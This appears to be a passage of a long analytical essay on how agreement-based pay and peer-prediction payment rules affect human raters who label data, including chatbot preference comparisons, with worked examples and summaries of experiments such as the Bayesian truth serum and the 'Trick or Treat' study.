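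This habit of asking colleagues differs from what Miceli et al. saw, where raters mostly took their doubts to a superior. The Indian raters were working against an hourly count, and a neighbor could answer faster than a client. Raters on the Venezuelan platforms often had no superior to ask. They wrote guides for one another in Spanish, with translations of the categories, more examples and advice on avoiding bans. A newcomer who labels hate speech with such a guide is following a colleague's account of what the platform accepts, which may be two or three guesses away from the requester's own policy.

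### How much of this applies to chatbot raters

None of the four studies followed people who compare chatbot answers. The most similar tasks were on one of the Venezuelan platforms that Miceli and Posada studied, where a technology company recruited people to evaluate its search engine. Raters marked the better of two lists of up to eight search suggestions, or compared the company's results with a competitor's. The tasks were timed, but raters could write comments, which the other platforms didn't allow.

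The instructions for one result-scoring task told raters, "We value your individual opinion", and warned a few lines later that "judges providing low quality responses will be banned and not paid". The first line invites descriptive labeling, and the second is an ordinary threat against careless work. But the instructions didn't explain how anyone would tell a low-quality opinion from an unusual one, so a cautious rater would give the opinion she thought most likely to be accepted.

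Another task on the same platform asked workers to play an automated assistant. A social media company gave them facts for answering users' questions and a stock sentence for questions they couldn't answer. A chatbot later trained on those conversations would learn the company's idea of a helpful reply, even though workers typed the replies.

The contracts for chatbot data that Lambert describes suggest a similar chain. If the buyer discards a vendor's first batch, the vendor has to work out what the buyer disliked. The gas-station team had the same problem with less money involved. Written rules solve only part of it, because they can leave someone to decide how to handle a topic such as the voting age.

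Suppose ten raters at an outsourcing firm get the voting-age question, and seven of them prefer the frank answer. One asks the team leader what to do. The guidelines don't cover it, the client's contact won't reply before the deadline, and the team leader reasons that no client has ever complained about a chatbot being too careful. He tells the team to choose the reticent answer, and all ten do. The client receives a unanimous preference for reticence and might well use it as a gold question in the next contract. The label reflects the team leader's guess about what the client wants, even though most of the raters preferred the other answer and the client never stated a view.

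The effect could be weaker or stronger in chatbot work than in image work. It could be weaker because a laboratory that hires doctors or programmers to judge technical answers is paying for their judgment, so they may be harder to overrule than someone outlining a dented door. People who work alone from home may also have no team leader to ask. It could be stronger because a dent is visible in a photograph, while a checker comparing two reasonable answers about politics has only her own opinion of what the client wants. A rater who thinks the checker is wrong then has less to appeal to. The size of the effect on chatbot labels is uncertain, though I would be surprised if it were small on contested topics.

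Labeling firms already keep records that could show whether labels reflect raters' own judgments or their clients' interpretations. The Buenos Aires firm keeps files on how each client's instructions changed, partly so that it can prove it labeled the data as the client asked. The Indian centers log every label that a checker changes. For a chatbot project, these two kinds of records would show which answer each rater chose before anyone corrected her, and who decided that the other answer was better.

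## Why paying for agreement rewards guessing other raters' labels

In an outsourcing firm, a checker or team leader can tell a rater which answer the client wants. On an open labeling platform, there may be nobody to ask, and the requester may not have decided on the answers. The requester can still check a rater cheaply by comparing her labels with other raters' labels for the same items. Agreement-based pay means paying raters, or keeping them on, according to how well their labels match other raters' labels.

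### Rules that tie pay or work to matching

Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on September 30, 2026 according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026), let requesters automate this check with a setting called SimplePlurality, described in Amazon's *HIT Review Policies*. The software gave several workers the same questions, looked for an answer that enough of them shared, and scored each worker by how often she gave the shared answer. Requesters could set a score at which the software approved the work and a score below which it rejected the work.

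| Question | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Shared answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | coat | sweater | coat | coat |
| B | blue | blue | green | blue |
| C | large | large | large | large |
| D | Furry | fur | furr | none |
| Agreement score | 100% | 66% | 66% | |

Question D doesn't count, because no two workers typed the same thing. If the requester had set the rejection line at 70, workers 2 and 3 would have lost their pay for all four answers. Requesters could reject work for any reason, as Silberman and Irani point out, so worker 2 would have had no remedy even if the garment really was a sweater.

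Amazon's own examples were milder. In its *Review Policy Use Cases*, three workers screen 20 photographs, including five gold questions, for inappropriate content. Each worker must get at least four of the gold questions right to be paid, and agreement on the other 15 photographs only helps the requester decide which labels to trust. The documentation shows that requesters could pay for agreement on Mechanical Turk, but not how many did.

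Toloka, another labeling marketplace, had a similar rule. According to its help page *Majority vote*, last updated in July 2023, requesters could treat an answer as correct if three of five raters chose it. A rater's share of "correct" answers could become her skill score, which requesters used to decide who could see other tasks. One sample setting banned a rater from the project if she had answered at least three items and matched the majority on less than 65 percent of them. Only the requester could see the reason for a ban. Toloka's *How to check Tolokers* (Tolokers are its raters) also suggested rewarding raters based on their match percentage and paying highly skilled raters more.

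Such rules appeal to requesters mainly because they cost little. Toloka explains elsewhere that gold questions take up part of the budget because the requester pays for answers it already knows. Many requesters collect several labels per item anyway, so scoring each rater against those labels costs almost nothing extra. For example, *Full Characterization of Adaptively Strong Majority Voting in Crowdsourcing* (Boyarskaya and Ipeirotis, 2021) analyzes the widely used practice of buying more votes on an item until agreement passes a set threshold.

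Toloka warned requesters not to use the majority rule for tasks without a correct answer, and gave "Which image do you like best?" as an example. The question of which of two chatbot answers a rater prefers can also have no correct answer.

Research projects have used agreement rules too. In *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), crowdworkers read a text and wrote statements that were definitely correct, maybe correct or definitely incorrect. Workers then checked one another's statements, and the majority label became the gold label. Workers risked disqualification if they matched the gold label less than 70 percent of the time or if their own statements failed the check too often. The project disqualified eight workers. It also paid a $5 bonus each round to those who had done more than 25 tasks and had at least 95 percent of their work pass the check.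 The bonus was meant to encourage good writing, but a writer could also earn it by avoiding statements that people might read in two ways.

*Annotator in the Loop* (2024) tied hourly pay to agreement on a task closer to questions of value, labeling prosocial concepts. It hired two groups of four raters at $15 an hour for 17 hours a week. One group kept up a good speed and agreed well, and after a few weeks its rate rose to $18, about $51 more a week for each person. If the raters knew the reason, anyone who held out for an unusual reading would have been risking her colleagues' raise as well as her own.

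There is less direct evidence about preference data. Liu and colleagues list contracts that compare raters' labels among the established ways of managing quality, though they consider these methods poorly suited to preference labels. But laboratories that keep only the raters with the highest agreement are using a form of agreement-based pay, since the raters they drop lose their income.

### What a match payment rewards

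Suppose raters see chatbot jokes and report whether they like each one. For half of the jokes, 90 percent of raters like any given joke, and for the other half, 60 percent do. A rater can't tell which half a joke comes from. She earns 1 if her report matches that of another rater, picked at random, and 0 otherwise. For now, assume that the other rater answers honestly.

She reads a joke and dislikes it. Her dislike makes it more likely that the joke comes from the less popular half, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. Among jokes from the popular half, 10 percent of raters share her dislike, and among the rest 40 percent do, so

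P(popular half, given that she dislikes it) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.2

The chance that the other rater likes the joke is then

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66

The same steps for a joke she likes give 0.78. Her expected earnings are:

| Her own view | Reporting "like" earns | Reporting "dislike" earns |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the joke | 0.78 | 0.22 |
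| She dislikes the joke | 0.66 | 0.34 |

She should report "like" whatever she thinks. If other raters work this out, they will do the same, and an honest "dislike" will then earn nothing. Honest raters would have disliked a quarter of the jokes, but now nobody reports disliking any, so the labels no longer distinguish the jokes that 60 percent of people enjoy from those that 90 percent enjoy. Average earnings rise from 0.67 to 1 per joke. The requester sees perfect agreement and may conclude that the raters have become more careful.

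With two possible answers, paying for agreement rewards honesty when raters who dislike an item expect more than half of the others to dislike it, and raters who like it expect more than half to like it. Suppose only 20 percent of raters liked the jokes in the weaker half. A rater who disliked a joke would then expect another rater to dislike it with probability 0.72, and one who liked a joke would expect agreement with probability 0.77, so both would do best by answering truthfully. In the original example, her dislike lowered the chance that the other rater liked the joke from 0.75 to 0.66, which is still above one half.

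Paying raters to match each other does little harm when they nearly all agree on an item and know it, as when one answer is garbled and the other is clear. It does the most harm when a rater suspects that she is in the minority. If people from one group find a comment insulting but most raters find it harmless, the payment discourages members of that group from labeling it insulting, and a requester who wanted to learn about the group would learn very little.

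Payment for agreement depends on what the other raters report, which may differ from what they think. In the voting-age example, most raters prefer the frank answer but read the guidelines as favoring the reticent one. A rater who prefers the frank answer may know that most of her colleagues do too. She will still click the reticent answer if she expects them to follow the guidelines, and they may be clicking it because they expect the same of her. The payment can therefore produce labels that most raters privately disagree with.

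A rater might ignore this incentive because it is small. At 2 cents a match, honesty costs her 0.64 cents for each joke she dislikes, or $1.60 over 1,000 jokes, and many people would give that up to avoid lying. A ban would cost her much more. Suppose a requester ignored Toloka's warning and applied the 65 percent rule to these jokes, with each joke rated by her and four others who answered honestly.

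| Rater | Share of answers that match the majority | Chance of a ban after three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always clicks "like" | 91% | 2% |
| Answers honestly, with typical tastes | 80% | 10% |
| Honestly dislikes every joke | 29% | 80% |

When pay depends on agreement, the safest rater is one who can guess the majority label without reading the jokes. Scoring raters against the majority also changes who stays in the pool, as a screening test does.

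Some payment rules are designed to remove this incentive, for example by paying more when raters agree on an answer that is less common than expected.

### How economists use match payments to measure norms

The economists Krupka and Weber (2013) deliberately used the same incentive in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* to measure social norms, which they define as collective perceptions of how appropriate different actions are. They needed participants to report what others would call acceptable rather than their own opinions, so they paid them for giving the same answers as other participants.

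Krupka and Weber recruited 199 subjects at three US universities and had them read about a person deciding how to divide $10 with a stranger. The subjects rated each possible choice on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". At the end, the researchers picked one choice at random. Subjects whose rating of that choice matched the most common one in their session earned $5 or $10 on top of a $7 fee. Krupka and Weber say that this gave people an incentive "not to reveal their own personal preferences" and to match the responses of others.

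This is a coordination game, in which players do well by choosing the same thing, whatever it is. Everyone could earn the bonus by rating every action "very appropriate". In practice people look for an answer that stands out, and Krupka and Weber expected a shared sense of right and wrong to make one stand out.

The ratings support this. One group read about a person who starts with $10 and may give some of it away. Another read about two people who start with $5 each, one of whom may take from the other. The possible outcomes are the same in both games, but the ratings differed. When the person choosing ended up with $8 and the other with $2, the average rating on a scale from −1 to 1 was −0.44 if they had given $2 and −0.67 if they had taken $3. For nearly every action, more than half of the raters gave the same rating. When other students played the two games for real money, the ratings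 helped predict how their choices would differ between the games.

A norm measured this way should not depend on who is asked. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, ran the procedure with people in the position of the giver, the recipient and a bystander. The three groups had different interests but reported much the same norms. This consistency is useful for measuring norms, but it is a serious fault when the aim is to learn what each person values, because the payment has removed the differences the requester wanted to record.

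Krupka and Weber also left out a neutral rating, since they thought people trying to match might choose the middle of the scale just because it was the middle. Raters paid for agreement on a five-point preference scale could do the same with any pair they found hard to judge. *Measuring social norm variation across contexts* (Huffman, Kohno and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that added visual labels to the matching task. The labels distorted the results only where there was no clear norm. Contested comparisons of chatbot answers often lack a clear norm, so raters might coordinate on whatever is easiest to see, such as which answer is longer.

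### The same question with and without a match payment

If Krupka and Weber's method works, adding the same payment to a question about opinions should also collect perceived norms. Huffman and colleagues came close to testing this directly in January 2024, when they repeated the rating task with 751 people in an online sample chosen to resemble the US population. One group rated each choice for a fixed fee. Another answered the same question with a reminder that they would earn $2 more if their rating of a randomly selected choice was the most common one. The table shows the average ratings for the five choices that leave the decider with more than half of the money.

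| | Giving version | Taking version |
|---|---|---|
| Own rating, no bonus | −0.25 | −0.68 |
| Same question, bonus for matching | −0.42 | −0.64 |

People who gave their own ratings judged taking more harshly than not giving, by 0.43 points, while the difference was 0.22 among those paid to match others. Huffman and colleagues suggest that people who are unsure what others will guess may rely on the dollar amounts, which are the same in both versions, and focus less on how the money changes hands. If a rater comparing two chatbot answers doubts others will notice a subtle difference, she might likewise ignore it, even if it matters to her.

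Even the group without a bonus had to judge what was *socially* appropriate, which the researchers defined as what most people agree is correct, so their answers already involved some guessing about others. Paying people to match might change answers more on questions of personal taste, where a person's own view has more room to differ from the expected one, but this experiment can't show that.

The instruction to match seems to have mattered more than the money. Huffman and colleagues told a further group to guess the most common rating without paying them for it, and this group's ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the paid group. A project that stresses agreement in its guidelines may therefore get the same effect as one that pays for it.

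Many people also misunderstood the task. Before starting, participants had to say how they should respond. Almost half of those in the matching groups got this wrong on the first attempt, compared with less than 10 percent of those giving their own ratings. One of the wrong options was to report their own beliefs, so some raters on a project with an agreement bonus probably keep answering honestly because they haven't worked out what the bonus rewards. Participants couldn't continue until they answered correctly, but raters on a labeling platform usually have to learn how the bonus works from their scores, and those who stay longest have the most time to do so.

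Reports of people's own views have weaknesses too. Huffman and colleagues warn that on controversial subjects people may adjust unpaid ratings to look good, and that nobody can verify these ratings. In their data, though, the unpaid ratings predicted behavior in the original games slightly better than the matched ratings did.

### When thinking about other raters improves the label

Thinking about peers' answers can also improve labels. A 2011 experiment in an online labor market compared social and financial incentives for workers who classified material by answering set questions about it. Workers generally did better than chance, but their accuracy depended heavily on the difficulty of the task. They were more accurate when they were asked to think about their peers' responses and offered money for it. Because those conditions combined the two, the gain can't be credited to either alone.

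These workers were answering questions that had correct answers, and the researchers could score them for accuracy. Other people's likely answers were therefore evidence about the truth. Suppose, using the numbers from the joke example, that the items are web pages that all contain an advertisement. On half of the pages 90 percent of raters notice it, and on the other half 60 percent do. A rater who sees no advertisement should expect another rater to have seen one with probability 0.66. If that makes her look again, or just change her answer to "yes", she corrects a mistake.

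The rater who disliked the joke had reported her own taste accurately, and changing her label to "like" made it false. The arithmetic and the payment are the same for both raters, but the change moved the first rater's label closer to what the requester wanted to know and the second rater's further away.

Even on factual questions, rewarding agreement can penalize the best raters. If a photograph contains an obscure banned symbol that only one of three raters recognizes, her correct label will differ from the majority's. An agreement score counts that label as an error, which gives her a reason not to flag such symbols in the future.

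The benefit might extend to some questions of value. A rater who asks herself how others would take a joke may realize that it mocks a disability, and dislike it for reasons of her own. A company might also want to know which answer most users would prefer, in which case it wants raters to guess well about other people. But the payment rewards guesses about the other raters on the project, who may be guessing too. Suppose each of them wrongly believes that the rest like cautious answers. They will all report liking caution and be paid for agreeing, which will seem to confirm the belief, since those who prefer frankness have no reason to report it.

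## Payment rules meant to make honest labels pay

When a requester pays raters for matching each other, a rater who dislikes a joke but expects most others to like it earns more by lying. Economists and computer scientists have designed payment rules, called peer prediction, to prevent this. These rules score each rater against other raters' reports, so the requester doesn't need a correct answer. Honest reporting earns the most on average as long as the other raters are honest too.

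That condition is a weak point, because a rule that only compares reports with each other can also reward raters who all ignore their own views. Raters may settle into an uninformative equilibrium, where their answers are unrelated to what they think and nobody gains by being the only one to answer differently. Much of the research on peer prediction is about making these equilibria pay less than honest reporting.

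### Scoring a report as a prediction

The field began with *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), published in *Management Science* in 2005. In their method, a rater reports only her own view. The requester uses her report to calculate how likely another rater is to give each answer, then pays her according to how well those probabilities predicted the other rater's answer.

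In the joke example, 90 percent of raters like each joke in one half of the set, and 60 percent like each joke in the other half. If a rater reports "like", the requester calculates a 0.78 chance that another rater likes the same joke. If the rater reports "dislike", the chance is 0.66. One scoring formula that Miller and colleagues discuss is the natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the answer the other rater gave.

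| Her report | Score if the other rater likes the joke | Score if the other rater dislikes it |
|---|---|---|
| Like | ln 0.78 = −0.25 | ln 0.22 = −1.51 |
| Dislike | ln 0.66 = −0.42 | ln 0.34 = −1.08 |

A rater who dislikes the joke believes there is a 0.66 chance that the other rater likes it. Her expected scores are

"dislike": 0.66 × (−0.42) + 0.34 × (−1.08) = −0.64

"like": 0.66 × (−0.25) + 0.34 × (−1.51) = −0.68

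A rater who likes the joke expects a score of −0.53 for saying so and −0.56 for denying it, so honesty is best for both raters. The requester can turn the scores into positive payments by adding a fixed amount and multiplying by a positive number. Neither step changes which report is best.

The logarithm is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the highest average score by stating the probabilities she really believes. The requester infers the rater's probabilities from her report, and he gets them right only if the report is honest. She doesn't have to calculate anything, as long as she trusts him to do it correctly. In Miller and colleagues' example, a buyer has a bad experience with a product but thinks there is a 54 percent chance that the next buyer will have a good one. If she were paid for matching the next buyer's report, she would do better by praising the product. Under the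 logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.69 for an honest report and −0.75 for praise.

The method requires the requester to know in advance how opinions are distributed, and requesters usually don't know this for new material. Raters can also earn more by colluding. If everyone reports "like" for every joke, each rater scores −0.25 per joke, while honest raters average −0.56.

### Rewarding answers more common than people predicted

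In 2004 the psychologist Drazen Prelec published a rule, the Bayesian truth serum, that doesn't require the requester to know the distribution of opinions. Each rater gives her own answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. Her answer k then earns

ln(actual share giving k / predicted share giving k)

where the predicted share is an average of everyone's predictions (the geometric mean). A second score rewards her for predicting accurately. An answer therefore pays well if it is more common than people expected.

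Honesty pays because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than others do. A rater who dislikes a joke predicts that 34 percent of raters dislike it, while one who likes it predicts 22 percent. If 40 percent actually dislike the joke, the geometric average of the predictions is 26.2 percent, so "dislike" earns ln(40/26.2) = +0.42. "Like" earns −0.20 because 60 percent gave that answer and the average prediction was 73 percent. On a joke that 90 percent like, "like" earns +0.16 and "dislike" earns −0.83. A rater doesn't know which kind of joke she has read, so she weighs both possibilities. With many honest raters, her expected earnings from the answer itself are as follows.

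| Her own view | Reporting "like" | Reporting "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the joke | +0.02 | −0.33 |
| She dislikes the joke | −0.12 | +0.17 |

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* tested the rule with questionnaires that asked people whether they recognized brand names and scientific terms. A third of the items were invented, so the researchers could catch false claims. The rule heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize those items, and paying people by their scores made them more truthful.

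The rule requires raters to predict their colleagues' answers each time they give their own, which takes time. Thinking about those answers may also lead a rater who was ready to report her taste to wonder whether it is unusual, though the rule is designed to make reporting it worthwhile anyway.

### Subtracting the agreement expected on unrelated items

Raters on labeling projects usually judge many items each, and Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) used this to avoid asking for predictions. Their rule pays a rater for matching a peer on the same item and charges her if her report also matches the peer's report on an unrelated item:

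payment = (1 if her report matches the peer's on the same joke) − (1 if it matches the peer's on another joke)

The second term removes what she could earn just by giving the popular answer. An honest peer likes three-quarters of all jokes, since (0.9 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.75. "Like" therefore matches the peer's report on an unrelated joke with probability 0.75, and "dislike" matches it with probability 0.25. The expected payments are

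| Her own view | Reporting "like" | Reporting "dislike" |
|---|---|---|
| She likes the joke | 0.78 − 0.75 = +0.03 | 0.22 − 0.25 = −0.03 |
| She dislikes the joke | 0.66 − 0.75 = −0.09 | 0.34 − 0.25 = +0.09 |

Under a plain match payment, the rater who dislikes the joke gained by lying, but now she loses 0.09 if she lies and earns 0.09 if she is honest. If all raters report "like" for every joke, they match on the unrelated jokes as often as on the shared one and earn 1 − 1 = 0. Honest raters earn an average of 0.75 × 0.03 + 0.25 × 0.09 = 0.045 per joke, so coordinating on a single answer no longer pays better than honesty. Raters who all report the opposite of what they think would earn as much as honest ones, but they would have little reason to do so.

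Correlated agreement extends the rule to questions with more than two answers. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes explain in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics* that it counts two different answers as agreeing if one makes the other more likely than usual. On a five-point preference scale, "A is much better" from one rater and "A is slightly better" from another could count as a match. The rule guarantees that honest answers pay more than answers given without looking, but it guarantees only that they pay at least as much as other strategies. A rater who always softens "much better" to "slightly better" may lose no pay, and the requester loses information about how strongly the rater feels.

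Shnayder and colleagues also simulated large groups whose members gradually switch to whatever strategy has been paying better. Under plain match payments, and under the rule from Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, a group could end up giving the same answer to everything even if more than half of its members started out honest. When there were two possible answers and people's views were positively correlated, the Dasgupta and Ghosh rule led the groups to honesty from any starting mix of strategies.

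The reward for honesty is small, however. If a match is worth 2 cents, an honest rater earns 90 cents more over 1,000 jokes than one who clicks "like" every time without reading. The requester can make each match worth more, but then luck will also change pay by larger amounts. In *Practical Peer Prediction for Peer Assessment*, Shnayder and Parkes (2016) simulated several rules on three million grades that students in online courses had given one another. Correlated agreement produced the least variable rewards, but every rule paid fairly little extra for effort because the students often disagreed.

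### A rule for comparing pairs

The penalty works only if the unrelated item is interchangeable with the shared one, like two jokes from the same pile. Comparisons between pairs of chatbot answers don't meet this condition because they depend on each other. For example, a person who prefers A to C and C to B will probably prefer A to B. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) introduces a payment rule that uses this dependence.

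Take the voting-age question again, with the frank answer A, the reticent answer B, and an added answer C that sets out both sides and then leans yes. Rater 1 compares A with B, rater 2 compares C with B, and rater 3 compares C with A. Each report s is +1 if the rater picks the first answer named and −1 if she picks the second. Rater 1 earns

payment = s₁s₂ − s₁s₃

so she gains by agreeing with rater 2 and loses by agreeing with rater 3. If she prefers A to B, that is some evidence that A is good and B is bad in other raters' eyes too. Rater 2 should then tend to pick C over B (+1), and rater 3 should tend to pick A over C (−1). If both do, rater 1 earns 2 for reporting A and loses 2 for reporting B.

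The rule assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if raters tend to prefer A to C and C to B, they prefer A to B by a wider margin than either. The Bradley-Terry formula has this property. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, honesty is an equilibrium and no other strategy shared by all raters pays better. To supply the linked comparisons, a requester may need up to six times as many pairs as originally planned.

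The researchers tested the rule on existing data. From a dataset of people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, they selected 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan and had spent more than five minutes on the task. They chose women with similar backgrounds to limit violations of transitivity. They then calculated what each woman would have earned for reporting comparisons that matched her ranking. More than 75 percent would have earned a positive amount, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. In a related test on 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, they paid each user for agreeing with a friend about listening to Lady Gaga and charged her for agreeing with a non-friend. Honest reports earned an average of 0.37, and random ones earned close to zero.

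These tests show that honest reports beat random clicking on average, but nobody was actually paid or had the chance to work out a better strategy. Reversing a report reverses the sign of its payment, so the women in the sushi test whose honest reports earned a negative amount, who could be nearly a quarter of the group, would have earned more by reporting the opposite of their tastes. Some of them may only have been unlucky in which comparisons the researchers drew, but others probably had unusual tastes.

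The rule also assumes that, before reading the answers, a rater has no reason to expect other people to prefer one of them. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that raters rank the three answers A, C, B or B, C, A, with neighboring answers one Bradley-Terry point apart. Her own preference for A raises the probability she gives the first order from 50 to 88 percent, and an honest report earns her about 0.70. If she was already 95 percent sure that others favored B, the reticent answer, her preference raises that probability only from 5 to 28 percent. She then loses about 0.4 by reporting honestly and earns about 0.4 by reporting falsely. Chen and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for judging the quality of a chatbot's answers, but warn that it may fail for polarized matters such as political opinions.

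### Bonuses that depend on a cutoff

Under all these rules, honest labeling earns the highest score on average, which is enough to make it pay best on average if a rater's pay rises in step with her score. Companies often use cutoffs instead, such as a bonus for the highest scorers or a ban for the lowest. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that a cutoff can make dishonesty more attractive.

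One of their examples is the peer truth serum, which pays raters more for matching another rater on a rarer answer. The payment for a match is 1 divided by the share of raters who usually give that answer. In the joke example, a match on "like" pays 1/0.75 = 1.33 and a match on "dislike" pays 1/0.25 = 4. Honest raters average 1.12 a joke, and someone who always reports "dislike" while the others are honest averages 1. Now suppose the company draws one joke at random and gives a bonus only to raters who scored 4 on it.

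| Strategy, if other raters are honest | Average score | Chance of the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 1.12 | 8.5% |
| Always report "dislike" | 1.00 | 25% |

An honest rater wins only if she and her peer both dislike the joke, which happens 8.5 percent of the time. A rater who always reports "dislike" wins whenever her peer dislikes it.

A lottery can solve this problem. The company divides each score by the highest possible score and uses the result as the rater's chance of winning a fixed prize. A score of 4 always wins, and a score of 1.33 wins a third of the time. Honest raters then win 28 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for raters who always report "dislike". But the lottery adds luck, which makes a rater's pay a less reliable measure of how carefully she worked. Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of luck by splitting the questions into groups, scoring each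 group separately and averaging the lottery results.

They also propose enforced agreement, a rule for questions with two answers in which the requester decides in advance how many times each answer will count. If a rater may have 50 likes in 100 reports and gives 75, the software changes 25 of them, chosen at random, to "dislike" before comparing her with a peer, so she gains nothing by reporting the popular answer too often. Among the rules they compared that keep honesty the best-paid choice under a cutoff, this one usually responded best to effort with two answers. With three or more answers, it no longer guarantees that honesty pays best under a cutoff.

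### What people did when paid by such a rule

In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran the first controlled online experiment on how people respond to a peer prediction rule over time. They recruited 3,533 people on Mechanical Turk, including those in a pilot study. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games.

Players read a story about children trick-or-treating on Halloween. Each round, the children visit a house that is equally likely to be type A, where 20 percent of the candies are M&M's and the rest gummy bears, or type B, where 70 percent are M&M's. Each child secretly receives one candy. A clown then asks each child which candy they got and pays them based on their claim and the other children's claims. Players also read in the instructions that they could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check.

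Players in the first treatment stayed in the same groups of three for 20 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they could see a summary of the others' earlier claims. The software compared each player with one of the other two, chosen at random, and paid as follows.

| Player's claim | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

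When a player receives M&M's, there is a 59 percent chance that another player did too. If the others are honest, she expects $0.92 for saying M&M's and $0.67 for saying gummy bears. If she receives a gummy bear instead, she expects $0.90 for telling the truth and $0.57 for lying. A player therefore does best by being honest when the others are, and earns $0.91 on average. But if all three always say "gummy bears" they each earn $1.20, and if they always say "M&M's" they each earn $1.50. Each player received $1 for taking part, plus her average reward per round.

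After seeing the results of the first treatment, the researchers designed others to make coordination harder or less rewarding. The last group played alone for fixed pay.

| Treatment | Average if all are honest | What coordination pays | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Three players, table above | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | About 46% of games ended with everyone claiming M&M's |
| 2. Three players, $1.50 for any match and $0.10 otherwise | $0.98 | $1.50 for either candy | 36% ended with everyone claiming gummy bears |
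| 3. Four players, $0.80 each if everyone gives the same answer, but $0.90 for a player who switches | $0.90 | $1.50 for three players and $0.90 for the fourth, if they split three to one | Under 5% reached such a split, and none reached honesty |
| 4. Four players, 30 rounds, low pay if everyone gives the same answer | $0.50 | $0.15 | Under 2% coordinated, and none reached honesty |
| 5. One player, $0.90 every round | $0.90 | Nothing extra | Two-thirds of players were honest throughout |

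Gao and colleagues worked out each player's strategy by fitting a statistical model to the candies players received and the claims they made. A simpler method, which checked whether a player's claims matched a strategy in every round from some point on, gave almost the same results.

In the first treatment, a third of players claimed M&M's throughout the game, and another third switched to claiming M&M's partway through. Around 15 percent were always honest, but only about 5 percent of games ended with everyone honest. Players averaged $1.13, more than the $0.91 that honesty would have paid.

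In the second treatment, both candies paid the same, which the researchers hoped would leave players without an obvious answer to agree on. About 32 percent began honestly, twice as many as in the first treatment, but by the end fewer than 4 percent of games were honest. Players settled on gummy bears because they were slightly more common, at 55 percent of draws, and some said in the exit survey that they had done this deliberately. Raters who know that most people like a joke could settle on a shared answer in the same way.

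The third and fourth treatments mostly stopped players from coordinating on one answer but didn't make them honest. The third treatment's rule was complicated, and more than half of the players made claims that looked close to random. In the fourth, about 26 percent claimed M&M's every time by the end, even though that paid poorly if everybody did it. Making coordination harder or less rewarding didn't get players to behave like people on fixed pay, perhaps because the payment table had already turned the task into a game.

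The experiment is a warning about these rules, but its players were reporting candies that the software had assigned to them, not opinions they had formed. Saying "M&M's" when assigned a gummy bear doesn't misrepresent anyone's taste, especially when the instructions make clear that it is allowed. A rater asked whether a joke about her own religion is funny may be much less willing to lie for a few cents.

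Other differences make it hard to say whether peer prediction would work better or worse for labeling. Players learned their candy without effort, while a rater has to read two answers before she has a view. Gao and colleagues suggest that peer prediction may work better where honesty takes much more effort than guessing what others will say. Their groups also stayed together and saw one another's past claims, which made it easier to settle on the same answer. Raters on a large platform usually don't see other people's labels, though they may share advice on forums. The players on fixed pay played alone, so they may have been honest partly because they had no one to copy.

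Another experiment, by Faltings and colleagues (2014), had a better result. According to Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, it found that simple scoring rules can encourage effort, and workers didn't seem to coordinate on uninformative answers. They suggest that the difference may come from the number of possible answers, since workers will find it harder to settle on the same one when there are many. If so, the result gives little reassurance about preference data, where raters often choose between two answers.

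Gao and colleagues also cite a 2012 survey by John and colleagues that asked psychologists about their own questionable research practices. Psychologists scored with the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. They answered only once, so they couldn't learn from earlier rounds what others were saying. Peer prediction may work better in a single survey than on a project where raters see their scores for weeks.

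### Occasional checks by a trusted evaluator

If raters can coordinate, a requester might do better to check some of their work directly. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) make this argument in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* for students who grade one another's essays. A student can read an essay carefully or just glance at its length, formatting and grammar. If all the students grade by grammar, they agree almost perfectly, and a rule based only on their grades can't detect that they skipped the reading. The paper proves that no rule can guarantee that careful, honest grading pays everyone best if it uses neither outside checks nor advance knowledge of the students' opinions.

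Their alternative is simpler than peer prediction. A trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant, grades a random selection of the essays. A student earns more for agreeing with the evaluator on those and receives a fixed reward on the rest. Suppose that reading an essay takes effort she values at 5 cents, that she agrees with the evaluator 90 percent of the time if she reads it and 50 percent if she guesses, and that agreement pays $1 on a checked essay. Reading raises her expected pay by 40 cents on each checked essay, so it's worth the effort if the evaluator checks more than one essay in eight. She doesn't need to consider what the other students will do.

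For all the rules they could apply their test to, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that combining these checks with peer prediction requires more checking than giving fixed pay on unchecked essays. This is because peer prediction adds a reward for coordinating that the checks then have to outweigh. Gao and colleagues report that a system with fixed pay on unchecked essays worked well in a large class over three years.

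This solution suits tasks where the requester wants careful judgment of something that a trusted person can also judge. A trusted evaluator can't check which joke a rater likes. Comparing her answer with the evaluator's would make the evaluator's taste the standard, just as a gold question makes the requester's chosen answer the standard. A requester could check only pairs where one answer is clearly better and pay a fixed amount for the rest. But raters who can't tell which pairs will be checked may give the safe answer on contested pairs too.

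### Shared beliefs and shared guidelines

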